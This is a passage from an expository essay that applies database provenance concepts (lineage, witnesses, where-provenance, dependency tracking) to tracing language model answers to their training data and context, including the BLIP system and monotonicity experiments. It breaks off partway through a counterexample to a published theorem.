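# Database provenance as a basis for tracing language model outputs to training data and context

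## Queries, language models and three questions about origins

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and how it reached its present form. The term has a narrower, exact meaning in database research, where the provenance of a row in the answer to a query (a question put to a set of tables) identifies the parts of the tables that produced that row. In their survey *Provenance in Databases*, Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) attribute the need for provenance to a loss of central control over data. People once trusted a database because they trusted whoever kept it. On the web, many people copy, combine and alter data, so readers need to know its origin before they can judge its quality.

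Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, create the same need. They answer questions in fluent prose, but Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) point out in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* that nothing in the answer indicates where it came from. Whether the database definitions can help depends on how closely a language model resembles a database query.

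### Tables and queries

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row is a tuple, which has one value for each named column. A table is a set of tuples, so no row occurs twice and the order of the rows does not matter. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) proposed this model.

Take a company with three employees and two teams. One table, Staff, lists who is on which team:

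| Label | name | team |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Ana | Red |
| r2 | Ben | Red |
| r3 | Cai | Blue |

The other, Teams, lists where each team has its office:

| Label | team | city |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Red | Oslo |
| s2 | Blue | Oslo |

The labels are not part of the data. They only give each tuple a name.

A query computes a new table from the stored ones. The query "Which cities have staff?" looks like this in SQL, the usual query language:

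`SELECT DISTINCT Teams.city FROM Staff JOIN Teams ON Staff.team = Teams.team`

The query has two steps. A join pairs each Staff tuple with every Teams tuple that has the same team. This gives three tuples: (Ana, Red, Oslo) from r1 and s1, (Ben, Red, Oslo) from r2 and s1, and (Cai, Blue, Oslo) from r3 and s2. A projection then drops the name and team columns, which leaves three copies of (Oslo), and removes the duplicates. The answer is the single tuple (Oslo).

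Join and projection belong to a short list of operators from which people build queries. Cheney and colleagues define five:

| Operator | What it does | On the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | keeps the tuples that meet a condition | team = Red, on Staff, keeps r1 and r2 |
| Projection | keeps some columns and merges equal rows | the team column of Staff gives Red and Blue |
| Join | combines tuples that agree on their shared columns | Staff with Teams gives the three rows above |
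| Union | puts two tables with the same columns together | the Red staff and the Blue staff give Staff again |
| Renaming | changes the name of a column | city becomes location |

A query that uses only these five is a positive query. Positive queries are monotone, meaning that adding a tuple to the tables can add answers but never remove one.

Each operator has an exact definition, and the meaning of a whole query follows from the meanings of its parts. Anyone who has the query and the tables can therefore recompute every intermediate row and see which tuples went into it. Database systems use this to trace origins in two ways, which Cheney and colleagues call eager and lazy. An eager system rewrites the query to carry labels such as r1 through the computation along with the data. A lazy system leaves the query unchanged and works out the origins afterwards from the source tables, the output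 and the query itself. Both need the query to be a known program. The origin of Oslo can be defined as all five tuples, one pair that suffices, or the cell that held the word, and database theory has a separate notion for each.

### The same facts as text

The five tuples translate easily into five sentences:

> Ana is on the Red team. Ben is on the Red team. Cai is on the Blue team. The Red team's office is in Oslo. The Blue team's office is in Oslo.

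A language model that receives these sentences, followed by the question "Which cities have staff?", should again output "Oslo". The facts and the answer match those of the database, but a different kind of computation produces the answer.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. It does this by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" after the text "So long and thanks for". The model writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. This text is the model's context, and it begins with the user's prompt. Because the choice of token can involve chance, the same prompt may produce different answers,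 whereas a positive query on fixed tables has exactly one answer.

A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Training is the process that sets the parameters. In its first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge collection of text in turn, and each error leads to a correction. In the notation of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), pretraining approximately minimizes the average, over the training data, of

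−log p_θ(x_{k+1} | x_1, …, x_k)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x_1 to x_k are the tokens so far, and x_{k+1} is the token that actually comes next. This quantity is the loss. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.10, the loss is about 2.30 (with natural logarithms); at 0.60, it is about 0.51.

The correction uses the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. A training step goes the opposite way:

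θ_new = θ_old − η · (gradient of the loss at θ_old)

The small number η sets the step size. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) uses the usual picture of a point moving downhill across a landscape whose height is the loss. In practice, a step usually averages over a batch of examples. Later stages train the parameters further on instructions with responses, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and problems with a clear right answer. Training examples therefore include these as well as web pages and books.

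Each example in this procedure adjusts shared parameters that earlier examples have already changed and later examples will change again, so no example's contribution is stored separately. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the origins of training data, note that the parameters do not link back to the data by default. Major developers also keep the training data of their flagship models secret, so outsiders often cannot list the inputs, let alone trace an answer to them.

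A language model's parameters do not change when it answers a question. The prompt supplies only context, and the model computes the probability of "Oslo" from the whole context and the parameters together. Every answer therefore depends on both the training data and the context, and one can substitute for the other. Suppose a prompt contains a short biography of Charles Darwin and asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model may take the name from the biography or rely on the many pages about Darwin in its training data, and the reader sees the same name either way. The Oslo query has no second source, so it returns nothing if the Staff table is empty, whereas a language model may still name a city without the five sentences.

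### Retrieval and citation

A model's training data ends at some date and should contain no private files, so the model lacks recent news and a company's internal documents. Retrieval-augmented generation fills these gaps. The system searches for documents relevant to the question, adds them to the prompt and has the model answer from them. Jurafsky and Martin cover the method together with information retrieval, the older field of searching document collections.

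Many such systems also give citations, which point from an answer, or from one sentence of it, to a document that the system presents as its source. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares different ways of producing them. In one scheme, ALCE, the system retrieves 100 passages, selects the most relevant few and puts those in the prompt with an instruction to cite them. In another, RARR, the model answers first, a search engine then finds five web pages, and the model checks whether a short passage from one of them gives the same answer to the question.

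### Three questions

Three questions about origins follow from this, each asked of a particular answer from a particular model:

- **Training:** which training examples lie behind the answer?
- **Context:** which parts of the context lie behind it?
- **Citation:** which of the sources it cites, if any, lie behind it?

Work on the training question is called training data attribution, and work on the context question is called context attribution. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Large Language Model Sourcing*. They write the probability of an answer y as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), where x is the prompt, E any material retrieved from outside, M the model, T the training set and θ the parameters learned from T. The training question concerns T, and the context question concerns x and E. A cited source may come from the training data, the context or neither. RARR, for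 example, starts searching for sources only after y exists.

For the Oslo answer, the context question is which of the five sentences mattered. The training question is from which texts the model learned what an office is and how to combine two statements about the same team. If the answer cites the sentence about the Red team's office, the citation question is whether the model relied on that sentence or could equally have relied on the one about the Blue team.

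People want the answers for practical reasons. Lin and colleagues report from a project in which they take part that journalists who use a language model to extract officers' names from long police files often still read the files themselves to check the names. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but Hohensinner and colleagues find no general method for erasing it from a trained model. Thousands of authors have demanded payment for the use of their work in training, and paying them by contribution would require measuring how much each work contributed to the model's output.

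### Support and use

A source can "lie behind" an answer in two ways. The source supports a statement if its content backs that statement, and the answer uses the source if the source causally contributed to the answer. Worledge and colleagues brought both relations into one formal framework, calling the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

Their definition of support takes a source and a piece of an answer, read together with its question. It returns 1 if the source corroborates the piece and 0 if not. "Corroborate" can mean that the source contains the same words, or that the piece paraphrases the source or follows logically from it. The definition doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would support the same words if a different model had produced them.

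The definition of use depends on the model. It gives a training source a score between 0 and 1 for its importance to the answer, based on a comparison with a second model trained on the same data without that source. One version of the score measures how much the loss on the answer changes, and another measures whether the answer changes in meaning. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the difference with the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometers. Under the second version, the source does not count as contributing if the model trained without it answers "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing, but it does count if that model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers". Training data attribution methods at the time used the loss, although a change in loss need not correspond to a change in meaning. An appendix extends the idea to the prompt by removing a source from the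 context, asking again and comparing the results. This test requires only a second run of the same model, not a second model.

RARR shows how a text can support an answer without having contributed to it. Suppose the model gives the moon's diameter with no documents in its prompt, and RARR's search then finds an astronomy page with the same figure. The page fully supports the answer, but if it was published after the model's training ended, it cannot have contributed to it. The opposite case, in which a text contributes to an answer without supporting it, is harder to establish. Methods for training data attribution sometimes flag texts as influential that are unrelated to the answer's subject. Such texts don't support the answer, and the evidence that the model used them is only as reliable as the attribution method.

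Which relation matters depends on the purpose. A fact-checker needs to know which texts support an output, while erasing data and paying authors depend on which texts the model used. Someone repairing a model that gives false answers needs to know both, because removing an influential but unrelated text may leave the false statement in place.

Both definitions judge one source at a time, which causes a problem with the five sentences. Read strictly, no single sentence supports the claim that Oslo has staff, because Ana's sentence mentions no city and a team's office can stand empty. No single sentence passes the removal test either, provided the model reasons correctly. If Ana's sentence is removed, Ben is still on the Red team, and if the sentence about the Red team's office is removed, Cai and the Blue team's office still lead to Oslo. Every sentence therefore scores zero on both support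 and use, although the five together yield the answer and two of them would be enough. Worledge and colleagues leave the influence of groups of training sources to future work. Database researchers had the same problem with tuples, and their definitions address it by using sets of inputs.

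## Lineage, why-provenance and where-provenance

Lineage is one of the earliest of these definitions. Cui, Widom and Wiener introduced it in 2000 for data warehouses, large databases that companies assemble from many sources. The lineage of an answer is the set of all input tuples that took part in producing it.

### All the tuples that took part

The exact definition starts with a single operator, such as a join, applied to one or more tables. The lineage of an output tuple t consists of a subset of each table. In the wording of Cheney and colleagues, slightly simplified, the subsets must meet three conditions:

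1. Applied to the subsets, the operator outputs t and nothing else.
2. If one subset shrinks to any single one of its tuples while the others stay as they are, the operator still outputs something.
3. No larger subsets meet both of these conditions.

For a query with several operators, we apply the definition to one operator at a time, working from the answer back to the stored tables. The last operator in the Oslo query projects three joined rows, for Ana, Ben and Cai, onto the city column. All three rows are in the lineage of (Oslo) at this step, because projecting them together gives only (Oslo), and projecting any one of them also gives (Oslo). The join before it built these rows from all five stored tuples, so the lineage of (Oslo) is {r1, r2, r3, s1, s2}, which is the whole database.

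Lineage can also leave tuples out. Suppose the company adds a new Green team in Oslo to Teams as s3 = (Green, Oslo), but the team has no members yet. No joined row includes s3, so s3 is not in the lineage, even though it contains the word Oslo.

Cui and co-authors built lineage into a warehouse system called WHIPS, which traces simple queries by running a second, reverse query. For Oslo, the reverse query joins Staff with Teams, keeps the rows whose city is Oslo, and splits them back into their Staff and Teams parts.

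Running the original query on the lineage alone gives Oslo again, so the lineage is enough to reproduce the answer. But it does not show which tuples were needed together and which were alternatives. For example, the question "Which cities have staff from two different teams?" also has the answer Oslo, with the same five tuples as its lineage. If s1, the Red team's office, is deleted, Oslo is still an answer to the original question because of Cai and the Blue team, but it is no longer an answer to the new one. Nobody could predict this difference from the lineage alone.

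### Witnesses and why-provenance

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) keeps alternative derivations of an answer separate. Given a query Q, a database D and an answer t, a witness is a set of tuples that suffices to produce t, that is, any subset J of D such that t is in Q(J).

The five tuples have 32 subsets, and 17 of them are witnesses for Oslo. Most include unnecessary tuples. A witness is minimal if no proper subset of it is a witness. The minimal witnesses for Oslo are {r1, s1}, {r2, s1} and {r3, s2}. The question about two different teams has two minimal witnesses, {r1, r3, s1, s2} and {r2, r3, s1, s2}. Both contain s1, so deleting s1 removes that answer.

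Minimal witnesses also show how to remove Oslo from the answer to the original question. A deletion must remove at least one tuple from each of the three minimal witnesses, and the smallest deletions that do so are {s1, s2} and {s1, r3}. No single tuple is enough, which is why every sentence about the company failed the removal test. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) calls a tuple necessary if every witness contains it, and shows that for monotone queries the necessary tuples are exactly those whose removal makes the answer disappear. Projection and union create alternatives, so an answer can have many witnesses and no necessary tuple.

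Checking every subset soon becomes impossible, since n tuples have 2ⁿ subsets. Buneman and colleagues therefore defined the why-provenance of an answer as a smaller collection of witnesses, which one can compute from the operators of the query:

- A stored tuple has one witness, the set that contains only that tuple.
- Selection and renaming leave the witnesses of a row as they are.
- A join unites each witness of one row with each witness of the other.
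- Projection and union collect the witnesses of all rows that merge into the same output tuple.

For Oslo, the join gives each of the three joined rows one witness with two tuples, and the projection collects these witnesses. The why-provenance is {{r1, s1}, {r2, s1}, {r3, s2}}, which here equals the set of minimal witnesses. Cheney and colleagues prove that, for every positive query, the union of the sets in the why-provenance is the lineage. The lineage alone does not determine the why-provenance, as the two questions about Oslo show.

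The grouping carries information about the query. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) describes a system that infers a query from a few example answers. Examples alone usually fit many queries, so users also drag in the input tuples they think explain each example. In a user study with a film database, people managed this in the vast majority of cases, and up to four examples were typically enough to find the intended query. The users' explanations could omit repeated uses of the same tuple, which provenance polynomials record but why-provenance does not.

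### Where a value was copied from

Why-provenance concerns the existence of an output tuple, while where-provenance, defined by Buneman and colleagues, concerns the values inside it. Where-provenance traces each value to the cells it was copied from, identifying each cell by its table, tuple and column. Selection keeps a value's source cells, and renaming keeps them under the new column name. Projection keeps the source cells of the remaining columns. When projection or union merges identical rows, it combines the source cells for each column. In a join, a value in a shared column has source cells in both input tables, because the join requires the two values to be equal.

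The where-provenance of "Oslo" consists of the city cells of s1 and s2. Staff contains no city names, so none of its cells are included, even though every witness contains a Staff tuple. If the output read "Olso", where-provenance would identify the city cells to correct. If Oslo shouldn't be in the answer at all, why-provenance would be more useful, because the error might be in a Staff tuple that puts someone on the wrong team.

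The DBNotes system uses where-provenance to carry comments along with data. If an employee attaches the note "moving in June" to the city cell of s1, the note appears beside Oslo in the query's output.

Cheney and colleagues prove that, for positive queries, each source cell belongs to a tuple in the lineage. Some values have no source cell. In their travel agency example, a query averages boat trip prices of $200 and $400 to get $300, and no cell in the database contains $300.

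### Equivalent queries, different origins

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same answers on every possible database. Equivalent queries may still assign different origins to the same answer, because the operator rules depend on how the query is written.

The simplest query on Staff returns the table unchanged. A roundabout version pairs each employee with everyone on the same team, including the employee, and then drops the second name:

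π_{name, team}(Staff ⋈ ρ_{name→colleague}(Staff))

Here π is projection, ⋈ is join and ρ is renaming. Since everyone shares a team with themselves, this query also returns Staff. The origins of the row (Ana, Red) nevertheless differ, because the roundabout query produces it twice, once by pairing Ana with herself and once by pairing her with Ben:

| Notion | Simple query | Roundabout query |
|---|---|---|
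| Lineage | {r1} | {r1, r2} |
| Why-provenance | {{r1}} | {{r1}, {r1, r2}} |
| Minimal witnesses | {{r1}} | {{r1}} |
| Where-provenance of "Red" | team cell of r1 | team cells of r1 and r2 |

Few people would write the second query by hand, but database systems routinely replace a query with an equivalent one that runs faster. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) points out that this can change the provenance. Lineage stays the same if the queries use only selection, projection and join, and no table occurs twice in a query.

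Equivalent positive queries have the same minimal witnesses, however they are written. Whether a subset of the database is a witness depends only on what the query returns on that subset, and equivalent queries return the same answers on every subset.

A theorem in the survey by Cheney and colleagues gives a practical way to compute this stable notion. Applying the operator rules to any version of the query, then discarding every set that contains another set in the collection, leaves exactly the minimal witnesses. The theorem holds because every witness contains some member of the why-provenance. For a join, a witness J for a joined row must also produce both of the rows that the join combined. If J contains a why-provenance set for each of them, it contains the union of the two sets, which the join rule puts into the why-provenance of the joined row. Similar steps cover the other operators.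 Since every member of the why-provenance is itself a witness, a minimal witness must equal the member it contains.

This stability hides redundant steps in a query. The roundabout query used Ben's tuple, but the minimal witnesses for Ana's row do not include it. Someone looking for a mistake in the query needs to see such steps, so Glavic treats independence from syntax as desirable for tracing data but a hindrance for debugging queries.

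DBNotes also offers a stable version of where-provenance. It combines the source cells from all queries equivalent to the given one, and a finite number of these queries is enough to find every cell. The result can include cells that the original query did not copy. For example, if the company also had an empty Green team, s3, an equivalent version of the Oslo query could match its answer again against the city column of Teams, and "Oslo" would then also come from the city cell of s3. The combined result includes that cell even though the original query discards s3 at the join.

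### Monotonicity

Witnesses are informative about positive queries because these queries are monotone, so any set that contains a witness is also a witness. The three minimal witnesses for Oslo therefore determine all 17 witnesses, since a subset is a witness exactly when it contains at least one of the three.

This is a strong guarantee for a reader who wants to check an answer. Once they have confirmed that Cai is on the Blue team and that the Blue team's office is in Oslo, they can stop, because nothing else in the database can remove Oslo from the answer.

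The guarantee fails for an average. Suppose Staff also has a column for years of service, with 2 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 6 for Cai. The average is 4. One minimal witness is {r2}, because the average of Ben's 4 years alone is 4. Adding r1 changes the average to 3, so {r1, r2} is not a witness even though it contains one. The other minimal witness is {r1, r3}. A reader who saw only {r2} would conclude that the answer depends only on Ben, but changing Ana's or Cai's number would shift the average just as much as changing Ben's. The removal test has the opposite problem, because it makes Ben appear not to matter. Removing Ana gives 5 and removing Cai gives 3, but removing Ben leaves the average at 4. Lineage does better here because its rule for averages includes every row used in the calculation.

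Queries that check for the absence of a tuple defeat lineage as well. Suppose the company keeps three lists: teams that have requested a new office, teams whose request it has refused, and teams whose refusal it has withdrawn. Red is the only entry on each list. The query for requests without a standing refusal is

Requests − (Refusals − Withdrawals)

where the minus sign keeps the rows of the first table that are missing from the second. The answer is Red. The request alone is a minimal witness, since without any refusal Red would be in the answer. Adding the refusal removes Red, and adding the withdrawal brings it back. In the actual database, Red's success therefore depends on the withdrawal, which the minimal witness omits.

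Glavic uses a query of this form to show that lineage also omits the withdrawal. Refusals − Withdrawals is empty, so there is no row to trace back to either list, and the lineage contains only the request. Even a simple query for teams without staff has this problem. The Green team is an answer because Staff has no tuples for it, and a set of existing tuples can't include the missing ones.

### Provenance as dependence

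Cheney, Ahmed and Acar proposed a definition that also covers averages and negation. In their definition, part of an output depends on part of an input if changing that part of the input may change that part of the output. They borrowed it from program analysis, where programmers look for the parts of a program that could have affected a faulty result.

To make this exact, they attach labels to the parts of the input, which can be single values, rows or whole tables, and the computation passes these labels on to the parts of the output. The labels are correct if, for every label c, any two inputs that are identical except in parts labeled c produce outputs that are also identical except in parts labeled c. Changing the input only in parts labeled c can therefore affect only the parts of the output labeled c. Those parts may not change, and the label does not determine their new values if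 they do.

One of their examples is the function f(x, y) that returns y if x = 0 and x + 1 otherwise. For x = 3 and y = 8, the result is 4. Changing y alone cannot change this result, so it needs only the label of x. For x = 0 and y = 8, the result is 8 and needs both labels.

The definition handles the average correctly. It requires the average to carry the label on Ben's 4 years, because changing the 4 to 7 raises the average to 5. Removing his row would have left the average at 4, so deleting an input can miss a dependence that changing it reveals. The motivating example for the definition is a table of average molecular weights in which one average is negative, because the table of proteins gives a weight of −700. The labels on the faulty average lead back to the weights that went into it and to the identifiers that the query compared to match proteins with reactions, but not to the proteins'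 names, which someone looking for the error would not need to check.

The tracking is equally precise for the Oslo query. The query language keeps duplicates, so the output is a collection of three copies of "Oslo". Under the tracking rules, two copies carry the label of s1's city cell and one carries the label of s2's city cell. The collection as a whole carries the labels of all five team cells, since changing a team can add or remove a copy. The output carries no label from Ana's name, whereas lineage cannot separate her name from her team because it works with whole tuples.

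Testing one part of the input at a time can miss a dependency when alternative parts support the same answer. If the query becomes the yes-or-no question "Does Oslo have staff?", no change to a single team cell can alter the answer, just as no single deletion could. But the definition allows several parts to share a label, and parts that share a label may change together. If the three team cells of Staff share one label, moving everyone to a team without an office changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so the answer must carry that label.

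Attaching every label to every part of the output is always correct but useless, so the aim is to attach as few labels as possible. Cheney, Ahmed and Acar prove that no algorithm can always find the minimum. A yes-or-no query needs no labels exactly when its answer is the same on every input. Any two queries can be combined into the query "the two results are equal, or y is true", where y is an additional yes-or-no input. The answer to this query is "yes" whenever y is true, so it is the same on every input if and only if the two queries are equivalent. An algorithm that always found the minimum could therefore decide equivalence, which is known to be impossible in general for this query language.

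The rules for each operator may therefore add unnecessary labels, but they never leave out a necessary one. With these rules, the labels that a system can compute again depend on how the query is written, even though the definition of correct labels does not. For example, the difference x − x is always empty, so it depends on nothing, yet the rules give it every label in x. Rewriting x − x as the empty table removes them all.

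### What each definition requires

The operator rules for lineage, why-provenance and where-provenance apply only to an explicit query made of known operators. A language model's developer has the model's complete program, but it consists of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and its steps are not labeled as joins or projections.

One could instead treat the whole model as a single operator and the sentences in its context as one table. Lineage then fails, because its second condition requires every tuple of a table to produce some output without the table's other tuples. Glavic describes an artificial operator that violates this assumption by sorting a table, grouping neighboring rows in pairs and returning the first row of each pair. A single row gives no output, so every output row has an empty lineage. If the model names a city only when the facts require it, the answer "Oslo" would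 also have an empty lineage, because none of the five sentences about the company leads to Oslo by itself.

Where-provenance assumes that we can distinguish copied values from computed ones. In a query, the value in an output cell comes from identifiable input cells. A language model's output has no such link to its sources, so finding the same word in a source does not show that the model copied it from there.

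Witnesses require much less. We only need to run the computation on chosen subsets of the input and test whether the answer is the same, and we can do both for a language model and its context. But language models are not monotone, so adding input can remove an answer. For example, adding the sentence "Both teams left Oslo last year" should remove the answer here. A small witness in a prompt therefore lacks the guarantee it has for a positive query, where the answer remains whatever else is added to the input.

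Dependency provenance requires neither known operators nor monotonicity, but it does require deciding which changes to the input to allow. One allowed change that alters the output proves dependence, while proving independence requires showing that no allowed change alters it. A limited number of runs can show this only if there are few enough changes to try them all. The definition also assumes that the same input always gives the same output. A language model that samples its tokens violates this assumption, so a comparison must either fix the random choices or compare the model's probabilities instead.

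## The smallest part of the context that reproduces an answer

Lin and colleagues apply the database idea of a witness to language models. Their system, BLIP, takes a text, a question and a model's answer, and looks for a small part of the text from which the same model gives the same answer.

### Sufficient, minimal and strictly minimal

Let the text T be a sequence of sentences, Q a question about it, and A = L(T, Q) the answer that the model L gives. A selection P of these sentences, kept in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to A. Such a P is a sufficient context and corresponds to a witness in a database, with sentences in place of tuples and a model in place of a query.

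The whole text is always sufficient, so the definition is only useful together with a demand for small size. Lin and colleagues give two versions of this demand:

- P is minimal if deleting any single sentence from P changes the answer.
- P is strictly minimal if no proper part of P is sufficient, however many sentences that part leaves out.

The minimal witnesses of database theory correspond to the strictly minimal selections. Minimal and strictly minimal selections coincide for positive queries but can differ for other computations. Suppose five sentences contain the numbers 1 to 5, one each, and the question asks for their average, which is 3. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 also average 3, and deleting any one of them changes the result, so these four sentences are minimal. They are not strictly minimal, because 1 and 5 alone average 3 as well. Checking whether a selection of ten sentences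 is minimal takes ten runs of the model, while checking strict minimality can take 1,023.

A model may write "2012" in one run and "year 2012" in another, so BLIP needs a test for equivalent answers. If the possible answers form a fixed list, such as true and false, users can require an exact match. Otherwise, a language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues tested five models as judges, with four prompts each, on 2,000 labeled pairs of texts. The judges agreed with the labels about 94% of the time on average. BLIP compares every new answer with the original one, so small shifts in meaning cannot add up from step to step. A wrong judgment can still make BLIP delete a sentence that the answer needs.

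### The search

Deleting sentences one at a time from a full text is slow. On Qasper, a dataset of questions about scientific papers, it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP therefore prunes the text coarsely before it deletes single sentences.

For pruning, it divides the text into 20 blocks of equal size and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer. The ranking comes either from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, or from a language model that scores each block from 1 to 10. BLIP can then search the ranking in two directions:

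- Bottom-up, it tries the best block alone, then the best two, and so on until the answer reappears.
- Top-down, it runs a binary search over the number of top blocks to keep. If the top 11 blocks give the answer, it tries the top 6; if they do not, it tries a number above 11.

Before each test, the chosen blocks go back into their original order, since a different order could change the meaning.

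If the answer needs the top k blocks, the bottom-up search reads 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2 blocks. For k = 3, that is 6 blocks, compared with 22 for the top-down search, and for k = 10 it is 55, compared with 26. The recommended version starts with the bottom-up search and switches to the binary search if the top eight or so blocks are not enough. The published pseudocode for the binary search wrongly returns the last selection tested, even if that selection failed. For k = 3, it returns the top two blocks, which do not give the answer. An implementation has to keep track of the smallest selection that worked.

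In the second phase, BLIP goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. It repeats this until a whole pass deletes nothing. That last pass has tested every remaining sentence, so the result is minimal whether or not the task is monotone. A faster variant tries deleting one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one when a deletion changes the answer. Working from the end of the text saves money because successive prompts begin with the same words, and providers charge less for an opening that the model has already processed.

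If the model answers "Oslo" only when the sentences it is given imply it, BLIP's one-by-one deletion can be traced on the five sentences about Ana, Ben, Cai and the two offices. Working from the last sentence to the first, BLIP removes the Blue team's office, since the sentences about Ana and Ben still imply Oslo through the Red team's office. It then has to keep the Red team's office, deletes Cai's and Ben's sentences, and keeps Ana's. The result, Ana's team and the Red team's office, is one of the three minimal witnesses. Working from the first sentence to the last would have left Cai's team and the Blue team's office.

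Why-provenance collects alternatives like these, while the basic search returns only one. An extension of BLIP looks for several by repeatedly halving the text and continuing with the parts most likely to reproduce the answer on their own. It can miss some minimal selections. Looking for five selections instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of answering the question.

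### Results on seven datasets

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on five datasets of ordinary text, with 500 questions each, and two datasets of tables. They compared it with two simpler ways of finding evidence. One retrieves the sentences closest in meaning to the question, and the other gives the model its own answer and asks which sentences contributed to it. The table shows results for BLIP's recommended version, run with gpt-4o-mini. For the simpler methods, it shows how often gpt-4o gave its original answer again from the evidence they found.

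| Dataset | Texts | Share of text BLIP keeps | BLIP's cost relative to answering | Retrieving 10% of the text | Asking gpt-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | scientific papers | 3.3% | 1.3 | 78% | 65% |
| NL_DEV | Wikipedia | 4.6% | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 7.9% | 1.1 | 55% | 79% |
| CUAD | legal contracts | 2.8% | 1.4 | 62% | 71% |
| PubMedQA | medical texts | 11.3% | 1.2 | 49% | 76% |

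Retrieving only 1% of the text reproduced the answer in 9 to 23% of cases. The other two models that named their own evidence, gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2-flash, did worse on average than gpt-4o.

BLIP scores 100% on this measure because it only returns selections that have passed the test. A fairer comparison lets the simpler methods check their evidence too, and counts the whole document as read whenever the check fails. In that comparison, a person relying on gpt-4o's own list would have to read the equivalent of 26 to 36% of a document, compared with 3 to 12% with BLIP.

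All three models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may identify their evidence better, but the difficulty remains. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) presents a method for finding words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model predicts that it won't.

The two table datasets, Movie and Restaurant, come with the correct source tuples for each question, which allows a stricter test than reproducing the answer. BLIP found exactly the right tuples for 96 to 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the difficulty, and the set it found always contained them. Models that named their own evidence were exactly right for 58 to 83%. BLIP's high scores suggest that few of the questions had alternative derivations. On the Oslo question, which does have them, BLIP would return two tuples and so could not match the lineage of five.

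### How often more text preserves the answer

Positive queries are monotone. For a language model on a given text, Lin and colleagues define two weaker properties:

- A task is strongly monotonic if every selection that contains a sufficient one is itself sufficient.
- A task is weakly monotonic if, from every sufficient selection, one can get back to the whole text by adding one sentence at a time in some order, with the answer intact at every step.

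Some numerical computations, such as counting, are strongly monotonic in this sense. If part of the text already gives the full count of officers, any larger part that contains it gives the same count, because adding text cannot lower a count. Averaging is not strongly monotonic, because adding text can raise or lower an average.

To test strong monotonicity, the researchers took one minimal selection for each question, drew 100 random larger selections that contained it, and measured how many gave the original answer. For weak monotonicity, they searched for a chain of sufficient selections from the minimal one up to the whole text, and gave up after 500 tests. They used three of the datasets:

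| Model | Larger selections that kept the answer | Questions with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| gpt-4o | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| gemini-2-flash | 88.0% | 96.7% |

The middle column gives the percentage of larger selections that reproduced the answer, although the paper presents it as the percentage of strongly monotonic tasks. If 10% of the larger selections failed for every question, the figure would be 90% even though no task was strongly monotonic. The last column does count tasks, but both columns start from only one minimal selection per question, whereas the definition covers all sufficient selections. BLIP also finds its selections by deleting text while the answer stays the same, which favors selections that can be reached from the full context without the answer changing along the way.

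Newer models are not monotone either. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, but its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 2.4 points after a correction for chance. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its success rate fell by 10 points. The equivalent drop for Mistral Large 3 on another benchmark was 53 points. Even ten tokens of nonsense had an effect. Longer reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

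These questions came without source documents, so the effect may be larger or smaller when the prompt contains the evidence. The experiment still shows that irrelevant text can change an answer. The affected questions differed from model to model, so one could not predict from the question alone which answers would change. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces one possible mechanism inside the network. Information from an irrelevant sentence, such as one about computers placed before a question about a capital city, reaches the position where the model predicts its answer, along with the information that supports the answer.

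Both of BLIP's properties concern only parts of the text already in the prompt, so even if a task passed every test, that would guarantee nothing about documents added later.

### A minimal selection need not be strictly minimal

Lin and colleagues state as a theorem that in a weakly monotonic task every minimal selection is also strictly minimal. If this were true, BLIP's check of single deletions, which takes little compute, would rule out all smaller sufficient selections in nearly all of their tasks.

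Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose P is minimal, meaning that deleting any one sentence changes the answer, but P has a smaller sufficient part P′. They argue that, by weak monotonicity, sentences can be added to P′ one at a time until it becomes P, with every selection along the way sufficient. The last selection before P is P without one sentence. Since that selection is sufficient, deleting the sentence doesn't change the answer, which contradicts the minimality of P.

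The definition, however, provides a chain from P′ to the whole text T, and this chain need not pass through P. A text of four sentences is enough for a counterexample. Let the sufficient selections be

{1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

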